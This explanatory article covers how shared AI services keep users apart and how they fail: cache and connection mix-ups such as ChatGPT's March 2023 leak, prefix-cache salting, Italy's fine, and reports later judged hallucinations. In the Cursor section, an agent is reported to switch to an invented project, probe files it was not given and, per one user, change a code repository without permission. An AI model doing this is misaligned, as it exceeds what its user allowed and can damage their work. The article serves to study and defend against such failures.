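# Isolation failures and cross-user leakage in AI systems with per-user memory

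## How an AI service separates the users who share it

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each user sees a private conversation, but millions of people share the same databases, processors and model because a separate system for each of them would be very expensive. Many assistants also keep notes on a user's job, plans and preferences and use them weeks later, so the shared systems hold a growing amount of personal data that must be kept separate for each user.

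In shared computing, a tenant is a user or organisation whose data the service has to keep separate from everyone else's. An isolation failure occurs when one user's activity reaches another user against the service's rules, and it takes two forms. Cross-user leakage is the disclosure of one user's information to another. For example, Ana tells the assistant that she is looking for a new job, and when her colleague Ben asks for help with a staff plan, the answer mentions her job search. Cross-user contamination is a harmful change in one user's results caused by another user's preferences, instructions or conventions. Suppose Ana asks for dates with the day first, and the assistant saves this as a rule for the whole office. Ben then reads "03/04" in his itinerary as 4 March when it means 3 April, and goes to the airport on the wrong day, even though he has learnt nothing about Ana.

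Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, describe the separation of users as a fundamental assumption that often goes unstated. They define it in terms of ownership. A user owns the prompt and everything the system derives from it while answering, including the intermediate results and the output. The model has its own label because it belongs to no user. Users also share the processors and the serving software.

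### The path of a request

Ben opens the assistant and asks what he decided about his trip to Lisbon. The identity provider, which handles logins for all users, checks his password and issues a user ID that belongs only to him. This ID accompanies his request from then on.

Isolation depends heavily on where later components get the customer's ID. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) describes a design in which the ID is passed down only from the identity provider and the language model never chooses it. Models can now call functions, known as tools, to look things up, and a model could name the wrong customer in a call, by mistake or because an attacker's text steered it. In the paper's hotel example, the function that fetches reservations therefore has fields for the status, starting date and number of results, but none for the hotel. Even an attacker in full control of the model could not write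 a call that requests another hotel's bookings. A user with rights to several hotels picks one from a list that the server supplies, and the server checks the choice.

A server can correctly identify a user and still fail to check what that user may open. In experiments reported in *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), one client asked a model server to restore another tenant's saved conversation state, and the server did so in every trial. The model then wrote out the other tenant's secret in 126 of 200 trials. The other 74 were also isolation failures, because the server had restored the other tenant's state even though the model did not repeat the secret.

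Next the application fetches Ben's earlier messages. It finds them by a conversation identifier, the key under which it stores a conversation's history, and it should also check that the conversation belongs to Ben's user ID. Almost everything that carries these messages is shared with other users. *Scaling PostgreSQL to power 800 million ChatGPT users* (Zhang, 2026) describes a database system behind ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer service in which one primary server handles every write and nearly 50 copies of it answer reads. A cache, a faster store of recently used records, answers most reads before they reach the database. A proxy keeps connections open and reuses them for successive requests, which cut the time to connect from 50 milliseconds to 5 in OpenAI's tests. Zhang does not specify where conversations are stored in this system, but the pattern is common. Records travel through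 caches and connections that carried another user's data a moment earlier, and a mix-up there can send one user's record to another. This happened in March 2023, when ChatGPT returned cached records to the wrong users.

The assistant may also consult its persistent memory, which is stored text or records about Ben that it retrieves in later conversations. To find what is relevant, it searches a retrieval index, which represents the meaning of each text as a list of numbers. The search returns the texts whose numbers are closest to those of the question. Closeness does not depend on who owns a text, so Ana's note about her own trip to Lisbon may well be the best match for Ben's question. The application therefore has to restrict the search to records with Ben's user ID or give him his own index.

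Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of persistent memory, define a record's scope as the user, task, tool, time or group for which it may be used. They warn that private memory can leak across users when nothing enforces the scope. A record can also do damage without anyone reading it. In their example, a stored preference silently sets a tool's defaults, and a preference with too wide a scope would set them for other people too. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, similarly warn that when assistants use outside tools and keep shared state between sessions, contamination in one user's workflow may compromise others.

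The application now joins its own instructions, the memories, the history and Ben's question into one prompt and sends it to the model. For each token, the model computes key and value vectors, which are lists of numbers that it uses when processing later tokens. The KV cache stores these vectors so the system doesn't have to compute them again. With prefix caching, when a new prompt begins with the same tokens as an earlier one, the system reuses the cached vectors for those tokens. Prompts to the same assistant tend to start with the same long instructions, so there is a lot to reuse.

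Ben's request can reuse a cache entry from Ana's only if both requests produce the same label for it. vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, cuts the prompt into blocks and computes each block's label from its tokens, the previous block's label and a few extras, according to its *Automatic Prefix Caching* documentation. By default, the label does not include the user ID. An operator can add a salt, a string that goes into the first block's label, so that only requests with the same salt share entries. NVIDIA's *KV Cache System* lists a user ID or a tenant ID as possible salts. OpenAI does not share prompt caches between organisations, and within an organisation, a developer can set an optional key for each customer. A shared entry does not put Ana's words into Ben's answer, because his prompt must contain the same words to match it, but he may be able to infer from a faster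 response that somebody had sent them before.

The computation runs on a graphics processor (GPU), which works most efficiently on many requests at once. A batch is a group of requests, often from different users, that one GPU processes together. Ben's vectors are therefore stored in the GPU's memory next to those of other users. vLLM keeps them apart with a table that maps each request's number to that request's blocks of memory. Shi and colleagues state that every byte of private information in GPU memory must always have exactly one owner.

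All requests in a batch pass through the same weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. These weights normally stay fixed while the model answers, so one user's question does not change them. Some services add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a company can train for one user and attach to the shared model. Each adapter needs its own identifier, which vLLM includes in the labels of cached blocks so that it does not reuse vectors from one adapter with another.

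When Ben gets his answer and clicks a thumbs-up, the service may log the rating and the conversation under his user ID. Depending on its terms and Ben's settings, the company may later use them for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected examples. The company can also use ratings to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then use those scores to train the assistant. Before any of this training, the company can use the IDs to leave out anyone who has refused. Training then blends the remaining examples into one set of weights, and no weight belongs to Ben or to Ana. The system can therefore no longer separate users by fetching the right record, as it could at every earlier step.

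### Noninterference

The strictest account of what it means to keep users apart is more than forty years old. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, called it noninterference: one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does has any effect on what the second group sees. Their model is a machine with a set of users, a set of internal states, commands that change the state, and a function that fixes what each user sees in each state. Take any sequence *w* of commands from all the users together. Delete every command that came from A, and write *w* − A for what remains. A does not interfere with B if, for every possible *w*,

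out_B(*w*) = out_B(*w* − A)

where out_B is what B sees at the end. B's screen must look exactly as it would if A had never touched the machine. A user is isolated when this holds in both directions between that user and everyone else.

Goguen and Meseguer's machine always gives the same output for the same commands. A language model usually picks each token at random from a weighted list, so Ben can ask the same question twice and get two answers with nobody else around. The definition therefore needs an extension to probabilities: what Ben observes must have the same distribution whatever Ana does. For any behaviour *b* of Ben's, and any two behaviours *a* and *a′* of Ana's,

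P(O | *a*, *b*) = P(O | *a′*, *b*)

O stands for everything Ben can observe, including the text of the answers, how long they take, any error messages, and the number of cached tokens on a developer's bill.

The equation rules out both leakage and contamination. The distribution of Ben's answers depends on what Ana typed if her job search can surface in one of them (leakage) or if her date format can change his itinerary (contamination). However, the equation does not measure harm, and ordinary services routinely violate it without hurting anyone.

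One such violation comes from rounding. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab asked a model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with random token selection switched off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so a long sum comes out slightly differently when the order of the additions changes, and that order changes with the number of requests in the batch. Ana's traffic can therefore alter the wording of Ben's answer, even though nothing she wrote reaches him.

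One user of a shared AI service can also slow another down. *Token Latency Fairness* (2026) tested two clients on one system, one with a steady load and one with much heavier demand. The steady client waited up to 60 times longer for the first token of an answer than it would have with a reserved share of the processor.

### Why services relax the standard

Services could remove most of these effects, but they would run less efficiently. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the change increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42, though the researchers had not tried hard to optimise the code. Reserving part of a processor for every user would eliminate the waiting, but that part would be idle whenever its user wasn't sending requests.

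According to OpenAI's developer guide, writing a prefix to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal price of those tokens on most of its recent models, and each reuse costs 0.1 times. Processing the same opening in ten requests therefore costs 2.15 times the price of processing it once, compared with 10 times without a cache. If the ten requests come from ten customers and the developer gives each customer a separate cache key, none of them can reuse the cached opening, and the developer pays for ten writes, or 12.5 times the price. With separate keys, the developer recovers the extra cost of a write only if the customer sends more than one request.

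A service that learns from its users violates noninterference by design. If Ana marks an answer as wrong and the next version of the model gets it right for Ben, her action has changed what he observes, and presumably both welcome the change. A service that strictly enforced noninterference could never use one user's corrections to improve its answers for others.

In practice, then, the standard is the service's own rules, which is why the definition of an isolation failure refers to them. These rules typically bar Ana's content from reaching Ben but allow her use of the service to affect how long he waits. Enforcing a rule about content alone need not slow the service much. GIFT, a system built by Shi and colleagues, encrypts each user's data with a separate key, gives the serving software only encrypted data, and tracks which GPU memory belongs to whom. It lowered throughput, the amount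 of work done per second, by 4 to 10.7 per cent, with the highest figure for a version that also protects users from the machine's operator. GIFT does not address timing, and it protects data only from prompt to answer, so it does not cover what a company later does with its logs.

### Shared links and stolen accounts

In July 2026 strangers could read other people's Claude conversations through Google. Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*, reported that Reddit users had found a search phrase that brought up a long list of these conversations, some reportedly containing cryptocurrency wallet keys, names and addresses. All of them came from Claude's share button, which copies a conversation to a separate web address. Anthropic said that nobody can guess these addresses and that it gives search engines no list of them. According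 to Clarke (2026), in *Claude AI users' chats found to be publicly available online*, a spokeswoman added that links had appeared only if somebody had posted them where a search engine could see them.

The appearance of shared conversations in search results was not an isolation failure. The owner of each conversation had created a copy that anyone with the address could open, and unshared conversations stayed private. Many users probably did not expect a link meant for one friend to become a search result, though, and that is a fair complaint about the feature.

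Logins with stolen credentials fall outside the definition for a different reason. If a thief logs in with Ben's password, the identity provider issues Ben's user ID, and every later step correctly delivers Ben's data to that ID. Goguen and Meseguer likewise left user authentication out of their theory of noninterference, which concerns what passes between users once each command is attributed to the right user. Here, the thief's commands are attributed to Ben from the moment of login.

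## ChatGPT in March 2023: cached records returned to the wrong user

On Monday 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history. The fault lay in the connections between ChatGPT's server and its cache. The server identified each user correctly and requested the right records, but it sometimes read the reply to another user's request. The leak involved no stolen passwords or published links. OpenAI took the service offline that day and published an account of the fault later that week.

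### One reply behind

ChatGPT's cache of user information used Redis, an open-source program. OpenAI ran several copies of Redis as a cluster to spread the load. Its Python server connected to the cluster through a library called redis-py.

redis-py saves time by keeping a pool of open connections. A task that needs a record borrows a connection, sends its request, reads the reply and returns the connection for the next task, which may well serve a different user. The server used asyncio, a part of Python that lets a program switch to another task whenever one has to wait. OpenAI describes each connection as a pair of queues, with requests going into one and replies coming out of the other in the same order. A reply contains nothing to identify the request it answers, so the library takes the next reply in the queue.

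This works only if every task collects its reply. Suppose Ana opens her chat history and the server sends Redis a request for her record. She closes the page before the reply arrives, and the server cancels the task. Redis has already received the request and still replies, so the connection goes back to the pool with Ana's record unread. Ben then opens his history, and his task uses the same connection. It sends a correct request for Ben's record but reads the next reply in the queue, which is Ana's. Ben's record arrives behind it and stays in the queue until a third user's task uses the connection and reads it.

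| Event on the connection | Reply the server reads | Reply left unread |
|---|---|---|
| Request for Ana's record, then cancellation | None | Ana's |
| Request for Ben's record | Ana's | Ben's |
| Request for Carla's record | Ben's | Carla's |

An engineer writing on the blog selfboot.cn reproduced the shift. The engineer stored two values, "foo" and "bar", in a Redis server, requested "foo", cancelled the request after a millionth of a second, and then requested "bar" over the same connection. The second request returned "foo", and each later command also received the reply to the command before it. The experiment used one Redis server and no real users, whereas OpenAI had found the bug only in the part of redis-py that handles clusters. It therefore confirms how replies can slip out of order but does not measure how often this happened at ChatGPT.

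Most of the mix-ups at ChatGPT ended in an error message. If Ben's task expected a list of chat titles but received Ana's subscription record, the code could not use it, and Ben had to try again. If Ana's unread reply was also a list of chat titles, the server displayed it to Ben, because it was in effect checking what kind of data it had received but not whose it was. OpenAI did not publish the proportion of mix-ups that showed one user's data to another. If there were ten equally common kinds of record in random order, one stray reply in ten would fit the next request.

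According to selfboot.cn, redis-py used to close a connection after any interruption, but a 2022 change limited this to errors in Python's ordinary "Exception" class. Since version 3.8, Python has placed cancellations outside that class, so redis-py no longer closed the connection when a request was cancelled. A user of the library reported the problem publicly on 17 March 2023. Three days later, at 1 a.m. Pacific time, OpenAI made a server change that unintentionally caused a surge in cancellations, which made the rare fault common enough for people to notice.

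### What other users could see

Besides the titles, the first message of a new conversation may have appeared in someone else's history if both users were active at about the same time. OpenAI then found that the same bug had affected billing details for ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. Between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m., a subscriber who opened "Manage my subscription" might have seen another active subscriber's name, email address, payment address, card type, card expiry date and last four card digits. Some subscription confirmation emails also went to the wrong people and showed another user's card type and last four digits, but full card numbers were never visible.

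OpenAI estimated that the bug may have made payment details visible for 1.2 per cent of the Plus subscribers who were active in those nine hours. The estimate covers subscribers whose details could have been seen, whether or not anyone saw them. A stranger could see the details only by opening a misdirected email or visiting the subscription page at the wrong moment, and OpenAI believed that the number of users whose data anyone actually saw was "extremely low". This is plausible, but the company gave no figure. It also said that similar errors might have occurred before 20 March, though it had confirmed none. Earlier cases are quite possible, since the flaw dated from 2022.

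Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, closed its investigation with its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024*. According to that decision, a user reported the problem to OpenAI at 7:50 a.m., nearly seven hours after the change to the server, and the people potentially affected included 440 in Italy.

The Garante also described a different cause, errors in the code that distributes traffic across OpenAI's systems. These errors duplicated some pairs of prompts and answers and put them in other users' queues. Taken literally, this would mean that ChatGPT's answers went to the wrong people, which OpenAI did not report. But elsewhere in the same decision, the Garante called the cause a bug in an open-source library. Its first description may be a confused version of the two queues. OpenAI's explanation is better supported because an outsider has reproduced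 the library's failure, although the Garante withheld parts of its evidence from the published text.

The March 2023 incident was a confirmed leak because the chat titles came from stored records and OpenAI traced how they had reached the wrong accounts. By contrast, similar-looking reports about Claude in June 2026 may have described text that the model invented.

### Repairing the library and checking the owner

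The redis-py developers needed three attempts to fix the bug. In version 4.5.3 they delayed cancellation until the library had read the reply, so that no unread reply stayed in the connection. This protected only some of the ways a program can send commands, and the engineer at selfboot.cn could still reproduce the bug. The test that came with the fix had missed this because it waited a full second before cancelling, by which time the reply had arrived and there was nothing left to cancel.

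Another developer tested for the fault reliably by placing a small relay between the program and Redis. The relay delayed traffic by a tenth of a second in each direction, so a test could cancel a request while its reply was still on the way. Version 4.5.4 extended the protection to all commands and passed the test. But the contributor who had written the 2022 change objected that programs could no longer abandon a stalled request, and showed that this could freeze the entire program.

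That contributor wrote the final fix, in version 4.5.5, which closes the connection whenever a cancellation interrupts the reading of a reply. In the example, Ana's unread record is discarded with the connection, and Ben's task uses a new one. Opening an extra connection after each such cancellation adds the delay that the pool was meant to avoid. A service loses the most time this way when cancellations surge, as they did on 20 March.

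OpenAI sent the library's maintainers a patch and tested its own fix. It also improved the cluster to make connection errors less likely under heavy load, and searched its logs to make sure that messages were available only to the right users. The most broadly useful measure was a check that cached data matches the user who requested it. OpenAI did not publish the code, but in principle each cached record carries its owner's user ID, and the server compares this with the current user's ID before using the record.

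In the example, the check runs after Ben's task has read Ana's record but before the server shows it to him. The IDs differ, so the server can discard the record and fetch Ben's from the database. The check doesn't stop Ana's reply from staying in the connection or Ben's from ending up behind it, so Carla's task will fail the same check unless the server closes the connection. Users may have to wait or may see an error, but they don't see each other's data.

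Checking Ben's request would not have prevented the leak, because he asked for his own record, which he was allowed to see. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, by contrast, the model server received a request for another tenant's saved state and should have refused it. A service needs to check both the request and the data it returns.

Comparing two IDs takes almost no time, but developers must store an owner with every private record and apply the check wherever the program reads the cache. This includes background work such as sending a subscription email, where the server has to compare the record's owner with the account that will receive the message. The check doesn't catch a stray reply containing a different record of Ben's own, because the IDs match. Ben then sees the wrong page, but no one else's information.

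### The Italian case

News of the leak led the Garante to open an investigation, and on 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante based the order on wider concerns, namely that OpenAI did not properly tell people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training its models on personal data, produced false information about people, and did not check users' ages. On 11 April it agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, none of which concerned the cache. They included a clearer privacy notice, a way to object to training and an age check.

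The Garante decided the case on 2 November 2024 and published the outcome on 20 December. It fined OpenAI €15 million under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law:

| Reason for the fine | Amount |
|---|---|
| Legal basis for training, privacy information and age checks | €9,000,000 |
| Failure to run the public information campaign as ordered in April 2023 | €5,680,000 |
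| Failure to report the March 2023 breach to the Garante | €320,000 |

The breach therefore accounted for about 2 per cent of the total, and the charge was that OpenAI had failed to report it. The GDPR requires a company to notify the competent authority of a breach, where feasible within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. OpenAI had notified the Irish regulator on 23 March, within the deadline, and included the number of people potentially affected in each country. It said it was about to open an Irish subsidiary and had expected the Irish regulator to pass the information on. The Garante replied that OpenAI had no base in the EU at the time, so it had to notify the authority of every country where the breach affected people. The Garante nevertheless rated this violation as low in seriousness, because few Italians were at risk, the data was of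 an ordinary kind, and OpenAI had fixed the problem quickly.

OpenAI challenged the decision. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had the authority to make it.

Under the GDPR, a company with a base in an EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator, its lead authority, when its processing affects people in several member states. The Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such a base on 15 February 2024, nearly nine months before the Italian decision. The Garante had sent Ireland the matters it considered ongoing and kept those it considered finished, including the missed notification. The court rejected this division, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data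 Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority if there is no final decision yet. The court added that a regulator's authority should not depend on whether a violation was finished or continuing, since someone would then have to examine the violation to find out who was allowed to examine it.

The court did not consider OpenAI's nine other objections, including one about the duty to report the breach, so it did not rule on whether OpenAI should have notified Italy.

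The annulment is the latest recorded step in the case. PPC Land, a trade news site, reported in *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (June 2026) that the Garante could still appeal it to the Corte di Cassazione, Italy's highest court. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* lists no appeal.

Lawyers disagree about whether anyone can now pursue the charge over the breach. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), expects the Irish regulator to deal with all the alleged violations. Christakis and Monga, in *Establish, Then Escape* (2026), doubt that it can, because its authority comes from OpenAI's Irish base and the conduct ended before that base existed. Their objection is especially strong for the missed notification, because the deadline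 passed on 23 March 2023, according to the Garante, and OpenAI founded its Irish company the next day.

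## Reports from 2025 and 2026 that were, or may have been, hallucinations

On 29 May 2025, a security researcher told OpenAI that gpt-4o-transcribe, one of its speech-to-text models, was returning answers meant for other people. The researcher had sent it long recordings and received unrelated text in several languages. One output was a financial analysis of a Kazakh petrochemical company, with calculated ratios and Cyrillic headings.

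The researcher considered whether this was a hallucination, meaning plausible text that a model makes up. To test this, the researcher asked ChatGPT for the same analysis without web search. ChatGPT replied that it had no financial statements for the company, and the researcher concluded that the earlier analysis must have come from a stranger's session with web search switched on. By mid-July no human at OpenAI had replied, so the researcher published a warning without technical details.

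OpenAI explained the fault the next day. Its software had cut recordings above a certain limit to nothing, so the model received an empty input. No error message warned the user, and OpenAI had already fixed the fault. The researcher rechecked the analysis and found that most of its figures were suspiciously round, such as 17,000,000, and did not match public filings. The researcher then withdrew the claim and apologised.

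A language model chooses each token based on the tokens before it. If there are none, it draws the first token more or less at random, and each choice then narrows the subject until the text reads like a real document. The Magpie project produces training data this way, by giving models an almost empty prompt and collecting the conversations they write. The researcher's test with ChatGPT had shown only that ChatGPT lacked the company's real figures, which a model doesn't need to write a false report.

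### DeepSeek and Cursor

In May 2026, users of the Chinese assistant DeepSeek described a similar problem. According to vc.ru's *Пользователи DeepSeek рассказали о баге, из-за которого чат-бот присылает фрагменты из переписок*, they chose quick mode, switched off web search and typed part of the marker that opens the model's reasoning. The assistant then produced what looked like its reasoning about other people's questions, sometimes with personal data. *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek回應個別字符觸發異常回覆* (etnet, 2026) reported that when users asked the assistant to repeat the question, it gave one that seemed to come from a stranger.

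An editor at vc.ru could not reproduce the fault. On 19 May DeepSeek said that its engineers had investigated fully and found no leak, only hallucinations triggered by special characters. It promised to train the model to handle such characters better.

DeepSeek's explanation is plausible. A lone marker gives the model hardly more information than an empty prompt, and if the user then asks it to repeat "the question", there is no question to repeat. The model may write one to suit the answer it has just given. But DeepSeek published no logs, so outsiders can't check the explanation. The editor's failure to reproduce the effect is weak evidence, because the company described it as occasional and may have changed something by then.

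Cursor is a code editor with an AI agent, a model that works through a task in steps and calls tools to read files or run commands. In July 2026, canardleteer reported in *Cross-tenant / cross-user session bleed* that the agent had switched to somebody else's project in the middle of a task. The user was working in English on a Rust program on a Linux computer when the agent began looking for files from a Chinese-language web project in a named Mac user's folders.

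Cursor replied that this was a hallucination and that no data had passed between users. canardleteer asked how the company could know, since it had not yet seen the conversation, and later posted the sequence of tool calls. The agent had searched the user's own code, run tests and edited files. Then, without a new message from the user, it tried to read a file in the Mac user's folder. Neither that file nor the others it tried, including some on a Windows drive, existed on the Linux computer. It finished with a design document in Chinese.

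The model wrote the strange paths before any tool had returned them, so they did not come from a file search or a web search. The model may have made them up, but the sequence does not rule out a leak. Cursor, or the company running the model, could have mistakenly delivered a reply meant for another user, and that reply might also have begun with a request to read a file on that user's Mac. The path would then have been part of the conversation, and the model could have continued the strange project by itself. The mixture of Mac and Windows folders is slight evidence against this, since one misdirected reply would more likely refer to one computer.

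When canardleteer questioned the agent, it called some of the details "oddly specific for pure invention". This is not evidence of a leak, because the model has no access to the servers' records and cannot trace where its earlier text came from. Cursor stood by its explanation but opened a ticket to investigate, and the user's last post was still asking for an update. Another user in the same discussion said the agent had worked on strangers' projects and changed an online code repository without permission. An agent that acts on an invented task can evidently do damage even if nobody's data has leaked.

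Cursor users have made other similar reports. In *Cross-session content leakage*, a user asked about a serial port and received unfamiliar file paths and error logs. In *Potential leaked user prompts in weird reasoning*, which concerns a version of Cursor from November 2025, the model's reasoning contained what appeared to be a stranger's questions about the phrase "it is not hard to verify that". Cursor suggested that the model had hallucinated the questions or that they came from text in the user's own project, but the user knew of nothing similar there. It seems quite likely that the model invented the questions, since models readily write both sides of a conversation.

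### The Claude reports

On 5 June 2026, five Claude models produced errors from 15:08 to 18:27 UTC, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption* (2026). During the outage, developers said some replies were unrelated to their prompts. *突发！Claude大面积宕机，用户竟收到“别人的对话”* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, described a screenshot in which a user found an unfamiliar task, an article about sport in Colombia. TechRound quoted Moritz Wallawitsch, an AI specialist at RogoAI, who wrote that Anthropic's API, the interface through which other companies' programs use Claude, was "leaking customer data".

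Anthropic's status page listed the event as "elevated errors". VPNCentral noted that the company's incident report covered the errors and each model's recovery but did not mention any exposure of customer data. By 7 June Anthropic had neither confirmed nor denied the claim, according to 新智元. TechRound wrote that Anthropic was investigating it but gave no source. The web security company cside wrote in *AI API security* (2026) that the reports looked like replies sent to the wrong customers, but told readers to treat this as an early interpretation. cside sells monitoring software for web pages, so it has some commercial interest in the more alarming explanation, though its caution here was appropriate.

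An outage makes a leak more likely because requests time out and programs cancel them. Cancelled requests put replies out of order in the redis-py failure of March 2023. A gateway, the server that passes requests on to the model, can also get replies out of order. HTTP allows a server to send a short interim message before its real response. If the gateway treats the interim message as the whole response, it may send the real one to the next customer on the same connection.

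But an outage can also make hallucinations more likely, because a failing system may pass the model an empty or damaged prompt. If several developers receive unrelated text on the same afternoon, that is good evidence of a shared fault but much weaker evidence that the text belonged to other customers.

The next month, milesrichardson-edb, in *[Bug] Potential session/cache leakage between workspace instances or consumer accounts*, reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had suddenly asked what bricks to use for a Minecraft temple. The account belonged to a business workspace with zero data retention, meaning the provider does not keep prompts and answers after processing them. A leak was still possible, because a service can send a reply to the wrong user without storing it.

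The conversation did contain a possible cue for Minecraft. One tool had listed the files of a common Python package, including one called minecraft.py. A file name is a weak cue for a reply about building a temple, but models do sometimes pick up on stray words. The reporter also described a second episode, on a phone, and said that both had occurred in the first response after a pause of more than five minutes, when the cached prompt was no longer available. A mix-up in prefix caching should appear when the service reuses stored vectors, but after a cache miss the service computes them again from the user's own text. The pause therefore makes a prefix-cache leak less likely, but it has little bearing on whether a gateway swapped two replies.

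### Why vivid detail proves little

A language model can make up realistic names, folder paths and error logs because it has learnt what they look like from the many examples in its training text. Most of these users argued that what they saw was too detailed to be made up, pointing to a real company, a username or a coherent project.

Bayes' rule shows how much a detail should change the estimate. It compares how often the detail would appear if the text had leaked with how often it would appear if the model had invented it:

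P(leak | detail) = P(detail | leak) × P(leak) / [P(detail | leak) × P(leak) + P(detail | invented) × P(invented)]

The following numbers are illustrative, not measured. Suppose that 1 per cent of strange outputs are leaks and the model invented the other 99 per cent. Suppose also that 90 per cent of leaked texts contain convincing personal detail, compared with 30 per cent of invented ones. The probability of a leak, given the detail, is

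(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99) ≈ 0.03

The detail has roughly tripled the probability, but only from 1 to 3 per cent. If the starting probability during an outage were 10 per cent, the same detail would raise it to 25 per cent. That would justify an urgent investigation, though hallucination would still be more likely.

Even this may overstate the value of detail, because people tend to report only the outputs that alarm them. Someone who receives a few lines of gibberish will usually just try again. Nearly all the outputs reported on forums will therefore be vivid, whether leaked or invented, so vividness hardly helps to tell the two apart.

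Suppose an investigator finds an account that was active at that moment and has the same username and private project. Suppose also that investigators would find such a match for half of leaked texts but for only one in 10,000 invented texts, even among vivid ones. The match is then 5,000 times as likely if the text was leaked as if it was invented, and it raises the probability of a leak from 3 per cent to more than 99 per cent.

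A match between a model's output and real data suggests a leak only if the data is private. The Kazakh company in the 2025 case was real, but its name was public, and the figures that would have had to come from a report on it were wrong. A match with older data can also mislead, because the model may have memorised a real person's details from its training data. That would be a different privacy problem, unrelated to anyone's current session.

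### What the logs can settle

A user cannot search other people's accounts, so the provider usually has to look for the match. It first needs the request ID, a number attached to a single exchange with the model. With that, it can compare the prompt the user sent, the prompt the model received, the text the model produced and the text the user got back.

| What the logs contain | Most likely explanation |
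|---|---|
| The model received an empty or shortened prompt and produced the strange text | Hallucination after a processing fault |
| The model produced a normal answer, but the user received another request's answer | Leak after the model had answered |
| The prompt that reached the model included another user's text | Leak before the model answered |
| The prompt was correct, the model produced the strange text, and no other user's data matches it | Hallucination |

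The last row depends on a thorough search for a match. If the processor had mixed up two users' vectors in its memory, the logged prompt would still look correct, and only a comparison with the other requests running at the same time could reveal the fault.

Companies do not always check this much. In *Foreign code in agent response*, a Cursor employee examined the logs of one session and told the user that the whole chat was tied to that user's account alone. Hallucination was a reasonable conclusion because the strange text was generic template code for websites, but checking who owned the chat could not rule out a swapped reply. If a gateway sends Ana's answer to Ben, the application can save it in Ben's chat under Ben's user ID, and the chat's records would then look normal. Detecting the swap would also require comparing the saved answer with what the model produced for Ben's request.

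Privacy settings can hinder such a check. Cursor asked users to switch off privacy mode before trying to reproduce the fault, and under zero retention the provider may no longer have any text to compare. A provider could instead keep a fingerprint of each answer, a short code computed from the text with a secret key. Identical answers have the same fingerprint, so the provider could find a swapped reply without storing its text. The method fails if even one character has changed, and customers must accept that the provider keeps a trace of each answer.

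cside advises companies that use AI services to log details of their own requests and responses. These records can establish that a reply did not fit the request and give the provider an ID to look up, but the customer still can't tell whose reply it was, if it was anyone's.

### Planting a canary

A tester can avoid the argument about plausibility by planting a canary, a unique random string, in one place on a running service. If the string appears elsewhere, that proves a leak. Researchers also plant canaries in training data to find out what a model memorises.

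The tester opens two accounts that share nothing, puts a new canary string in a conversation in the first, and sends many requests from the second. A program searches every reply for the canary. If the tester puts different canaries in the chat history, the persistent memory and an uploaded file, the one that turns up also shows which of the three leaked.

A 128-bit canary is the result of 128 random choices between 0 and 1, usually written as 32 characters. There are 2¹²⁸ possible strings, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Suppose a model did nothing but guess, at a trillion different strings a second, for a hundred years. It would make about 3.2 × 10²¹ guesses, and its chance of hitting the canary would be

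3.2 × 10²¹ / 3.4 × 10³⁸ ≈ 10⁻¹⁷

or one in a hundred million billion. If the string appears in the second account, coincidence is not a serious explanation.

This holds only if the canary comes from a random number generator, rather than a language model, which may favour some patterns over others, and if the tester keeps it out of the second account's prompts and files. If a test script accidentally sent the same text to both accounts, the result would look exactly like a leak.

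A canary that never appears is much weaker evidence. If each request independently has the same small chance *p* of exposing the canary, the chance of seeing nothing in *n* requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent once *p* is greater than about 3/*n*. After a million clean requests, the tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about three in a million. At that rate, a service that answers a billion requests a day would still leak 3,000 times a day.

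Real faults are also spread unevenly across requests. The ChatGPT fault depended on cancelled requests, so a million requests that all finished normally would not have triggered it. Testers need to include cancellations, timeouts and heavy load, and they have to pay for every request. They may also need both accounts on the same server, which an outsider can't usually arrange.

Isolation can fail without the canary string appearing in a reply. In some trials in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, the server restored another tenant's state but the model did not repeat the secret, so a search of the replies alone would have missed the failure. Such a search would also miss an assistant that told Ben about Ana's job search in its own words but left out the canary beside it.

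Testing today also cannot establish what happened on 5 June 2026, because the fault may have disappeared when the outage ended. To find out, Anthropic would need its logs from that day or canaries it had planted beforehand.

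## Spring AI in 2026: a default identifier that merged users' memories

Spring AI is an open-source library for adding language models to Java programs. On 8 May 2026 its maintainers disclosed a flaw that could give one user another's conversation history. The flaw was in published code, unlike the cause of the Claude reports the following month. Spring's security advisory is titled *CVE-2026-41712* (2026), after the flaw's number in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It describes a possible leak but does not name an application where one occurred.

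### One history under the key "default"

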